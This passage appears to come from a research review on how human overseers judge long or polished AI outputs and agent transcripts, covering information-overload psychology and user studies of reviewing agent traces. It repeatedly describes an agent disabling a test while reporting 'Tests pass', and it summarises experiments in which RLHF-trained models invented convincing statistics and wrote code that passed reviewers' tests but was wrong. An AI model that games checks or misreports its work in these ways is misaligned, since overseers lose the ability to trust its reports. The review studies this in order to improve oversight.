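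In *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, Hwang, Lin and Lin pooled 31 experiments on bankruptcy prediction, the most common task in this literature. They found that people made worse decisions when they received more kinds of information and also when they received more of the same kind. If that carries over to transcripts, an agent that runs the same check thirty times makes its work harder to judge, even though a reviewer might take the repetition for thoroughness.

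Overload can also make people stricter. In a 1986 study by Blocher and colleagues, internal auditors who worked from tables rated more reports as high risk when the tables held more information. With graphs, auditors rated the most reports as high risk when there was little information.

### The detergent experiment and its critics

In the best-known consumer experiment, Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn asked students in 1974 to choose a laundry detergent. They varied the number of brands and the number of facts about each brand, and multiplied the two to get the total information load. The students also said what they wanted from a detergent, so the researchers could work out which brand suited each student best. At the highest loads, students picked that brand less often but felt more satisfied and more certain. A follow-up with 192 housewives, *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function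 of Information Load* (Jacoby, Speller and Berning, 1974), tended to confirm that people can use only so much information.

Russo (1974) objected within months, in *More Information Is Better*, that adding brands makes the best one harder to pick by luck. A student who guesses will pick the best of four brands 25% of the time and the best of twelve about 8% of the time. If students pick the best of four in 50% of cases and the best of twelve in 40%, they succeed less often but have gone from twice the guessing rate to nearly five times it. When the number of brands was held fixed, more facts about each brand tended to help. The same problem arises when reviewers are asked to name the faulty step in an agent's transcript, since a longer transcript has more steps to choose from.

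In 1982, Naresh Malhotra and two colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and found little sign of overload. But in his own experiment, published the same year, people choosing between houses made worse choices once they had ten or more houses or fifteen or more attributes to consider. The result for attributes is stronger evidence of overload than the result for houses, because adding attributes doesn't change the odds of guessing right.

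People outside the laboratory may not let themselves become overloaded. *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice* points out that Jacoby's participants were told to "examine and evaluate all the information". Jacoby himself concluded in 1984 that in most real situations people stop far short of overloading themselves. If he is right, the main thing to find out about reviewers is which information they skip.

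### How people cut a task down

John Payne studied this in 1976 by asking 18 people to choose an apartment. They had to turn over a card to see each fact, such as the rent or the noise level, and they talked aloud as they went. With two apartments, as Payne (1982) recounts in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, people weighed the good points of each against the bad. With more apartments, 17 of the 18 switched to some form of elimination. For someone with twelve apartments and eight facts about each, that might go as follows:

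1. Choose the attribute that matters most, say rent, and turn over only the twelve rent cards.
2. Discard every apartment above a limit without learning anything else about it. Suppose five remain.
3. Turn over the noise cards for those five and discard the loud ones. Suppose two remain.
4. Compare those two on the remaining six attributes, or stop early and take the first that seems good enough.

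This person has looked at only 29 of the 96 cards, including those in the full comparison at the end. But if an apartment is slightly over the limit and excellent in every other way, the person rejects it in step 2 without finding out how good it is.

Payne explains the switch as a trade-off between effort and accuracy. His account fits a reviewer who has thousands of transcripts and needs to decide which deserve a closer look. It fits less well when a reviewer has a single long transcript, because the extra length adds facts about one option rather than more options, and Payne found no evidence that extra attributes changed people's strategy. Olshavsky found the same in a 1979 experiment, except that people became more selective about which attributes they read.

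Chewning and Harrell (1990), in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, gave participants varying numbers of indicators (the "cues" in the title) and asked them to judge how close companies were to financial distress. To estimate how many indicators each person used, they fitted a regression to that person's judgements and counted the indicators that had a statistically significant weight. Some participants used more indicators each time they were given more. Others used fewer when they had eight than when they had six, and were unaware of it.

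This result is striking but calls for caution. The researchers sorted participants into the two groups by how many indicators they used, so a decline in one group is unsurprising. An indicator's weight can also stop being statistically significant because the person's judgements have become more erratic, even if they still look at that indicator. The study also could not show whether the judgements got worse. The researchers needed uncorrelated indicators to separate the weights, so they invented the companies, which left no real bankruptcies to check the judgements against.

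The more robust finding, which Hartmann and Weißenberger report from five studies, is that people use a smaller share of the information as the supply grows, though the total they use can still rise. For example, someone might use six facts out of eight, but only eight out of sixteen. In one of the five studies, people with more information also believed they had used more of it, and were worse at saying which facts had driven their judgements. A reviewer's feeling of having been thorough is therefore weak evidence that they were.

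### Whether what remains is superficial

People in these experiments mostly simplify by ignoring a great deal of information but keeping something that matters. Someone who chooses by rent alone does this, because rent, like noise, is a substantive consideration and not a surface cue. In a 2020 experiment by Hioki and colleagues, when managers' performance data outgrew what people could handle, those who don't much enjoy thinking concentrated on the financial measures. Those who do enjoy it tried to include the other measures as well, until the load became too great. Financial measures are familiar and easy to compare, but they are still substantive information about performance.

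People do seem more likely to keep information that is easy to use, though. Payne describes the psychologist Paul Slovic's principle that people use information in the form in which they see it and discount whatever they have to remember, infer or convert. This would lead an overseer to give "Tests pass" more weight than the disabled test in the billing example.

In an accounting experiment by Kelton and Murthy (2016), overloaded readers fixated on a company's headline earnings figure. They fixated on it less when they could click through to the detail behind it, but putting the extra information in footnotes didn't help. An agent's closing message also summarizes a larger body of detail, and reviewers might fixate on it in the same way, however well or badly it is written.

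Some of the evidence suggests that time pressure makes people more suspicious. In the 1970s, Wright reported that people in a hurry put more weight on negative information about their options. In a later experiment on gambles, people under time pressure spent more of their time on what they could lose and how likely they were to lose it. A hurried reviewer who sees the word "skipped" might therefore reject the work even when skipping a test was legitimate.

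*The effect of information selection, information processing and task complexity* (1996) reports an experiment in which 100 auditors made predictions. It distinguishes between choosing the right information and combining it. Poor selection limited the auditors' accuracy, and when they had more information to handle, so did difficulty combining it. Experience helped protect auditors against errors of selection but not errors of combination. By analogy, a senior engineer reviewing an AI transcript may know to look at the test file and still fail to connect a setting changed at step 40 with a failure at step 300.

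### Too many options

Psychologists have also asked whether having too many options puts people off choosing or leaves them less satisfied. The idea became famous through an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) at a grocery store's tasting table. Of the shoppers who saw six jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means that more options did harm. One of the experiments repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and found no effect. But the results varied more than chance would explain, with some large effects in each direction.

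Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and found a significant overall effect of assortment size once they accounted for the circumstances of the choice. Large assortments were more likely to do harm when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort.

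These two conclusions are compatible. An average near zero can result from harm in some conditions and benefit in others, and Scheibehenne and colleagues had found that people with clear preferences did better with more options. In their data, going from six pencils to thirty had an effect of −0.12 when the descriptions covered one attribute and 0.81 when they covered six. For MP3 players, the effect was −0.28 with four attributes and 0.54 with nine. Time pressure may matter too, since the effect in one chocolate experiment was 0.08 without it and 1.21 with it, though each comparison had only about 20 people.

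These effects depend so much on the task that any single length is unlikely to overload every reviewer. The studies also mostly measured satisfaction or whether people made a choice at all, and a reviewer can be satisfied with a wrong verdict.

### Long and complicated trials

Jurors usually have to reach a decision, and they must judge a long record that other people have assembled. In an experiment covering 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in American state and federal courts, researchers randomly allowed some juries to take notes and some to put written questions to witnesses. From the judges' ratings of the trials, the researchers identified three kinds of complexity: the difficulty of the evidence, the difficulty of the law, and the quantity of information. None was significantly related to how often judge and jury agreed on the verdict.

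Agreement with a judge doesn't prove that a verdict is right, because the same weak evidence could mislead both judge and jury. But if long trials made jurors rely more on surface impressions, and judges were better at resisting those impressions, judges and jurors should have disagreed more often in long trials. *Juror comprehension and complexity*, which draws on studies of three jury systems, also disputes the assumption that complex trials generally reduce comprehension. It argues that jurors' difficulties are often specific to the trial.

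Mock trials, where experimenters control the evidence, do show some harm. In one, adding more plaintiffs made jurors blame the defendant less, despite evidence to the contrary. Complex language in the same trial did not impair jurors' memory, but it made them worse at matching compensation to what each plaintiff deserved. Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001), in *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*, found that 120 mock jurors favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clearly on their side and the experts used technical language. Technical language also helped the distinguished scientist in Cooper and colleagues' mock trial.

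In a 2022 experiment, mock jurors read publicity about the defendant before the trial. When the language of the trial was highly complex, they used that publicity as a shortcut in setting damages. The publicity was not part of the evidence, so this result comes closest to showing that people fall back on something other than substance when they have more information than they can use. However, the experiment made the trial harder to understand, not longer.

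### Fading attention and rare flaws

Reviewers may also miss errors in long records for reasons unrelated to polish. The one studied longest is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less the longer they keep watch. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that.

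The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like baggage screeners. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Radiologists showed the same effect in a 2013 study. They missed about 12% of the cancers when half of the mammograms showed cancer, and about 30% when the test mammograms arrived among their ordinary cases, where cancer is rare.

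Part of the explanation is that people who rarely find a target learn to stop looking sooner and become more reluctant to report one. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, false alarms and correct detections both became rarer, which points mainly to a shift in the threshold for reporting a target. That shift would make b3 positive in the equation for acceptance and leave b4 and b5 near zero.

A transcript's length alone could cause this effect. If the agent in the billing example takes ten steps, the edit that disables the test is one step in ten. If the agent takes two hundred more idle steps, the edit is one in 210. Wolfe varied how many images contained a tool, not how much clutter surrounded it, so it is uncertain whether rarity among the steps of a single transcript affects readers in the same way. Wolfe's experiment more closely matches rarity across transcripts. Someone who has approved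 ninety-seven harmless commands out of the last hundred is in much the same position as a baggage screener.

Experiments could help distinguish these explanations. If attention fades, reviewers should miss more flaws near the end of a transcript than near the beginning, however polished the prose is. If reviewers miss flaws because flaws are rare, planting known flaws among the transcripts should help them catch the real ones. Airports already do something like this by projecting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-rays. Rewriting the agent's messages in plainer language should help if reviewers have been relying on polish, but should make little difference if the cause is fading attention or rarity.

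## People judging AI answers that vary in length and polish

Several research teams have rewritten AI answers in different styles or lengths and measured how people's verdicts changed. These answers are far shorter than an agent's transcript, and most are no longer than a few hundred words. But they are factually right or wrong, unlike the "strong" and "weak" arguments in persuasion experiments. Most of the studies vary only polish or only length, so they can show that a cue affects people but not that the effect grows with the amount to read.

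### Assertive and cautious answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions about style, including one to be authoritative and persuasive and another to be cautious and uncertain. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, and crowdworkers marked the errors they noticed. The authors checked a smaller set of answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures exclude answers in which the model refused the task.

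| Style of answer | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the authors found the most there. The crowdworkers marked more than half as many cautious answers wrong as the authors did, but only about a tenth as many assertive ones.

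The style instructions also changed what the answers said, so the results don't reflect tone alone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the errors in assertive answers may have been harder to spot. The percentages also seem to rest on only 50 to 60 answers per style, few enough that the true error rates may not differ at all. Even so, it is hard to explain why crowdworkers marked so few assertive answers as wrong unless they were partly influenced by tone.

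The workers probably didn't check many facts. They were supposed to look them up on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in a pair of answers.

Difficult language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. In the mock trial by Cooper and colleagues, however, jargon made a distinguished scientist far more convincing. The results may differ because a chatbot has no credentials for jargon to reinforce.

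General impressions also affected judgements of fact. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Workers marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than ordinary answers, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. When another group of workers gave each answer a single quality score, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did.

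These results suggest that b2 in the equation for acceptance, the effect of polish in short work, is above zero, but they don't provide an estimate of b5, the change in that effect with length. The researchers found that people preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive, but did not test whether an assertive tone helped long answers more than short ones.

### Longer explanations and confidence

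In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied tone and length in the same experiment. They showed 301 people AI answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

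They used two measures. For the first, calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and took a weighted average of the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

The other measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. If someone becomes equally more confident about every answer, their AUC stays the same, so it measures discrimination separately from the threshold.

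In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The readers were much worse calibrated than the models, and on the exam questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were wrong that their explanations did not convey.

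In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some answers had a long explanation (median lengths of 64 to 115 words), some had a short one (medians of 24 to 34 words), and others had only the opening statement (median of 9 words). The wording did not depend on whether the answer was right.

People were more confident in answers that sounded surer and in answers with longer explanations. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference. In the equation, the extra words raised the threshold term b3 and left b4 at about zero, so people became more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

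Most people didn't know the subjects, though, so their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC, was close to chance at every length and had little room to fall. On the exam questions, they also gave their own answers, which matched the AI's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. In the trivia version, they were not allowed to look anything up.

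Steyvers and colleagues report the effects of wording and length separately, but their design crosses the two, so their data could be used to estimate how one changes the other. The experiment produced about 7,000 judgements, with 40 questions per person. The estimate would still be hard to interpret. In the bare statements, people had only "I am sure" to go on, so tone might well matter most in the shortest answers, which is the opposite of what the fallback claim predicts. The long explanations also tended to repeat their doubts or assurances, so they differed from the short answers in how often they expressed confidence or doubt as well as in length.

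### Planted errors in short, medium and long answers

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether the length of an AI answer affects how well people catch errors in it. Twenty-four professionals judged AI answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Each answer contained reasoning and ended with a yes or no. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers put an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning unchanged. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers afterwards sorted them into short, medium and long thirds.

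| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected (95% interval) | Right answers accepted (95% interval) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42) | 72% (53–85) | −0.04 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71) | 81% (72–88) | 0.35 |
| Long | 31% (17–49) | 80% (54–93) | 0.10 |

The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and the J values are calculated from them. People were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were of medium length, as the researchers had predicted, and could hardly tell them apart when the answers were short.

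This is weak evidence because the seven wrong answers were split across three lengths, with only two or three at each. One easy error among the medium answers could have produced most of the peak. Since the researchers didn't write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, other differences between the questions may also explain the pattern. The intervals overlap, and they may be too narrow, because the statistical model allowed for differences between questions but not between people.

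All the planted errors were also of the same unusual kind, in which the answer contradicts itself, for example by reasoning towards "no" and then concluding "yes". Some participants noticed this, and one described "a switch at the end". Reading 150 words takes about 36 seconds at an ordinary pace, so no participant had to search for the error, whereas a reviewer in the billing example would first have to find the disabled test.

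The experiment tests the interaction between soundness and length (b4). Friedman and colleagues did not vary the tone or polish of the answers, so readers who missed errors in the long ones may have been swayed by their apparent thoroughness, or may have read them less closely.

### Dense answers with many references

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people rely more on surface features as the material gets harder. In the study, three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds. They tended to reward dense answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. When asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat wrote 386. The researchers thought Gemini's length and many references made its answer look better than it was.

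The evaluators were academics who knew the study's purpose, but they still missed serious problems. When the researchers asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter, Gemini replied that there was no such charter and then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected to the list.

These observations are believable, but they don't establish that reliance on surface cues grew. The researchers changed the questions and the evaluation form in every round and cut the number of questions from ten to seven to six, so they can't separate the effect of harder tasks from that of practice, fatigue or a different form. A simpler explanation for the apparent rise in attention to references between the first two rounds is that the researchers dropped the evaluators' citation ratings from the first round because of an error in pasting the citations into the evaluators' materials.

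The three evaluators also belonged to the research team, and the analysis was mostly qualitative. The study helps identify cues to test, such as the number of references, but it can't show that these cues influence judgments more as answers grow longer or denser.

### Persuasive explanations

In other experiments, people first see an AI system's conclusion and then read an explanation for it. The explanation gives them more to check, but it can also impress them.

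Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Those who read a ChatGPT explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those without help. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those without help. Many said the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted a source.

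Another group read ten Wikipedia passages instead, about 1,900 words per claim. They had far more to read than the people given explanations and spent two and a half times as long on each claim, but they did better on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, where they were right 54% of the time. Reading more therefore doesn't have to make people more credulous, at least if the extra text is evidence and they take the time to read it. The experiment compared different kinds of text, so we can't tell from it what would happen if the explanations were longer.

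*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasive style more directly in a preregistered experiment. The researchers asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The three styles of explanation were similar in length.

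The researchers expected persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but found no significant difference. They also did not find that explanations changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, but extremely persuasive explanations did not increase this further. Those explanations may have put some people off, since they used exaggerated language and people took longer to respond to them.

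An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. If so, seeing an explanation made people more trusting, and making the explanation more persuasive added little to that trust.

This null result seems to conflict with the large effect of tone on crowdworkers who were looking for errors. One difference is that participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could discover that persuasive explanations could be wrong. Another is that Hosking and colleagues compared assertive answers with openly doubtful ones, whereas even the neutral explanations in the Marusich experiment gave reasons for a definite prediction. Perhaps admitting doubt lowers people's trust more than adding persuasion raises it. In that case, the agent in the billing example would gain little by calling its fix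 "robust", but would lose a good deal by admitting it wasn't sure the fix worked.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern of more trust without better judgement, but its readers were language models standing in for non-experts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with or without a written explanation of up to 200 words. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of four tasks, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit.

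To test whether an explanation's content mattered, the researchers sometimes swapped in one written for a different week. Readers' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. This suggests that the mere presence of text raised confidence, but the increase was small, and the increase from the wrong explanation fell just short of statistical significance. In another of their experiments, the right explanation did not significantly increase confidence compared with no explanation.

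The effect was clearest in a fifth task, in which the readers judged whether a forecast was reliable. For half of the test, the researchers fed the forecasting program misleading data, which made its forecasts unreliable. The readers identified 30% of these unreliable forecasts without an explanation and only 15% with one. They also rated 98% of the sound forecasts reliable with an explanation, compared with 95% without one.

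Lukassen and colleagues describe this as false reassurance that weakens detection. However, in their statistical model, the explanations raised the odds of calling a forecast reliable about threefold for sound and unreliable forecasts alike. This pattern fits a shift in the threshold. The explanations made readers more lenient about all forecasts, which did harm only when the forecast was unreliable.

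Neither 2026 study varied the length of the explanations, so neither can show whether a persuasive or fluent explanation has a larger effect when it is longer.

### Training that exploits raters' impressions

False acceptance may rise because overseers judge differently when there is more to read. It can also rise if overseers judge as before but the AI system changes. Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

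Suppose a reviewer accepts every transcript that ends with a confident summary and rejects the rest. Before training, 80% of sound transcripts and 40% of flawed ones end this way, so the reviewer's J is 0.40. Training then rewards confident summaries, and they appear in 95% of sound transcripts and 90% of flawed ones. The reviewer now accepts 90% of flawed transcripts instead of 40%, and J falls to 0.05. The coefficients in the equation are unchanged because the reviewer gives the summary the same weight as before. Only the shares of sound and flawed transcripts that are polished have changed.

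Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems the model got wrong both times.

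| Task and source of the training reward | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward learned from untimed human judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. In the first set-up, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

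When the models were tested, people had three minutes to check an answer about a passage that would take roughly 15 minutes to read, or ten minutes to check a program. But the training rewards came from people who had no set time limit or, for programs, from automatic tests, so the experiment doesn't show that training on hurried people's approval causes the problem. It also doesn't show that hurried people are easier to fool. Testing that would have meant giving some people longer, such as an hour, but everyone who did a given task had the same limit.

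On the question-answering task, the trained model became better at seeming right. It invented convincing statistics, picked quotations that supported a wrong answer, and contradicted itself less often than before training.

The programs are a different case because training made them less polished. Wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer separate, labelled parts. Reviewers found them hard to follow and relied on their own tests, which were usually simple and which the programs had become good at passing. One wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a reviewer tried. The reviewers were checking substance, but not thoroughly enough. A plainer tone in the program or its description would not have helped them, but more demanding tests might have.

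In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise serious doubts about the original study's training. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

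The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models, but it may still be informative about the reviewers. If their ratings are sound, people with little time accepted many more wrong outputs once a model had been optimised for a flawed reward, even if the bugs made that optimisation unusually easy. The original researchers also report that when they rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs fooled people far less often.

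Hosking and colleagues report preliminary evidence from full-sized chatbots. Among answers that people rated equally good, those from Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from the other models. The models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the reason. But raters in the study gave higher scores to assertive answers, so training on such scores would probably encourage assertiveness.

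Developers can also make a cue more informative. Steyvers and colleagues used their data to simulate a chatbot that said "I am sure" only when its internal confidence was high and "I am not sure" when it was low. People's estimates then became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although people still relied on the wording. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate, because someone can know that the AI is probably wrong without knowing the right answer.

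Training could also make reviewers appear to fall back on surface impressions in long transcripts. Suppose developers reward agents for reports that users approve of, and users check the reports on short tasks but trust them without checking on long ones. The agents may then learn to write polished reports for flawed work mainly when the task is long. Reviewers would accept more flawed work in long transcripts even if polish affected their verdicts equally at every length.

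Researchers could distinguish this from a change in the reviewers by giving the same people short and long transcripts from before and after training, with all the closing messages rewritten in one plain style. If people then caught the trained agent's flawed work as easily as the untrained agent's, the trained agent's original closing messages had been misleading them. If they still missed more of the trained agent's flaws, the flaws had become harder to find, as they did in the tangled programs.

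## People checking what AI agents did

A reviewer can see from an agent's transcript where the work went wrong, if they read the right part and understand it. Small user studies show how people review transcripts, and data from software companies show how often they do.

### Errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's trace. Each study had twelve participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its trace starts with a plan, then describes each action and the reason for it, with summaries after each group of actions. Screenshots appear alongside, and the final answer comes at the end.

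In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, participants and the agent together produced wrong results on 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

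Many of the errors were small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, plans or screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Four focused on the final result instead of the trace, and another four looked further only if something in the result seemed wrong. Some had doubts but dismissed them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

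This study can't show that length caused the errors, because no participant reviewed a short trace. Participants were also handling three tasks at once, which would have made even a short trace harder to check.

### The "reasonable" process

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
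- The Specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each summary to judge three finished tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. They could still open the full trace. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

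| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | J | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 0.31 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 0.36 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 0.65 | 8.7 minutes |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason, given by six of the twelve, was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Four people cited the evidence shown, including one who accepted a wrong answer because the screenshots contained the kind of information they would have relied on themselves.

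This is the closest the three studies come to the idea that people fall back on impressions. But the soundness of the reasoning is part of the substance, so a sensible process isn't a surface cue the way a confident tone is. In the billing example, a good engineer would read the payment code, add a check and run the tests. A flowchart of those three steps would look fine but would leave out the edit that disabled a test. Someone who approved the work from the flowchart would have judged the plan correctly and assumed that the agent had carried it out.

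The pattern fits Kruglanski and Thompson's single-process theory, in which people rely on whatever evidence is easiest to use. A plan is short, and people can easily compare it with what they would have done, whereas checking its execution means going through the steps. This comparison also helped people find errors. One participant caught a wrong answer because the flowchart had no step for checking that a reviewer had a child.

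Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that overviews of the process made people too trusting. The table suggests this too, but each summary was tested on different tasks, so the Flowchart may have had the two hardest errors. The percentages for wrong answers represent 9 of 23 judgements with the Flowchart and 15 of 23 with the Specification. Even if each judgement were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.14. People using the Specification also took longer and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart, so some of the Specification's advantage may have come from the extra reading.

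### Quicker reviews and misplaced confidence

In the third study, the trace included a version of the Specification. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot, with the important part highlighted. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with the ordinary trace and half with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per task.

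The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

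According to counts worked out from the paper's averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new interface. They found errors faster with the new interface, but the small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, because they wrongly rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

The rise in confidence is more worrying. The researchers suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible, though they didn't test the interface without them. They based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. This makes the tick a surface cue, since it looks the same whether or not the agent's claim is true.

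A study of twelve people can show that a mistake happens and how people explain it. When half of them independently give the same reason for accepting a wrong answer, that reason is probably not peculiar to one person. However, the reason someone writes down may not be what persuaded them. A participant who was tired of checking would still have to write something, and "the process looked reasonable" is easy to write. In the third study, four people gave this kind of reason when they were right and two when they were wrong.

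Such small samples are much worse at measuring the size of an effect. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The interval for accuracy is compatible with the interface making people moderately less accurate or much more accurate, and the confidence result is based on 11 judgements per interface. None of the three studies varied the length of the trace or the tone of the agent's writing, so they provide no estimate of b5, which measures how the effect of polish changes with length.

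*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers tested the effect of involving people in either stage. People could repair flawed plans and fix mistakes in execution, which improved the results in some tasks. But taking part did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was right. The researchers suggest that plausible plans may have misled people.

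Taking part also increased people's cognitive load and made them less confident in their decisions, while the new Magentic-UI interface made people more confident. Confidence seems to depend on how a system involves the reviewer. People who are asked to correct a plan may be reminded of what could go wrong, and people who see a column of green ticks may assume that someone has already checked.

### Right answers from the wrong method

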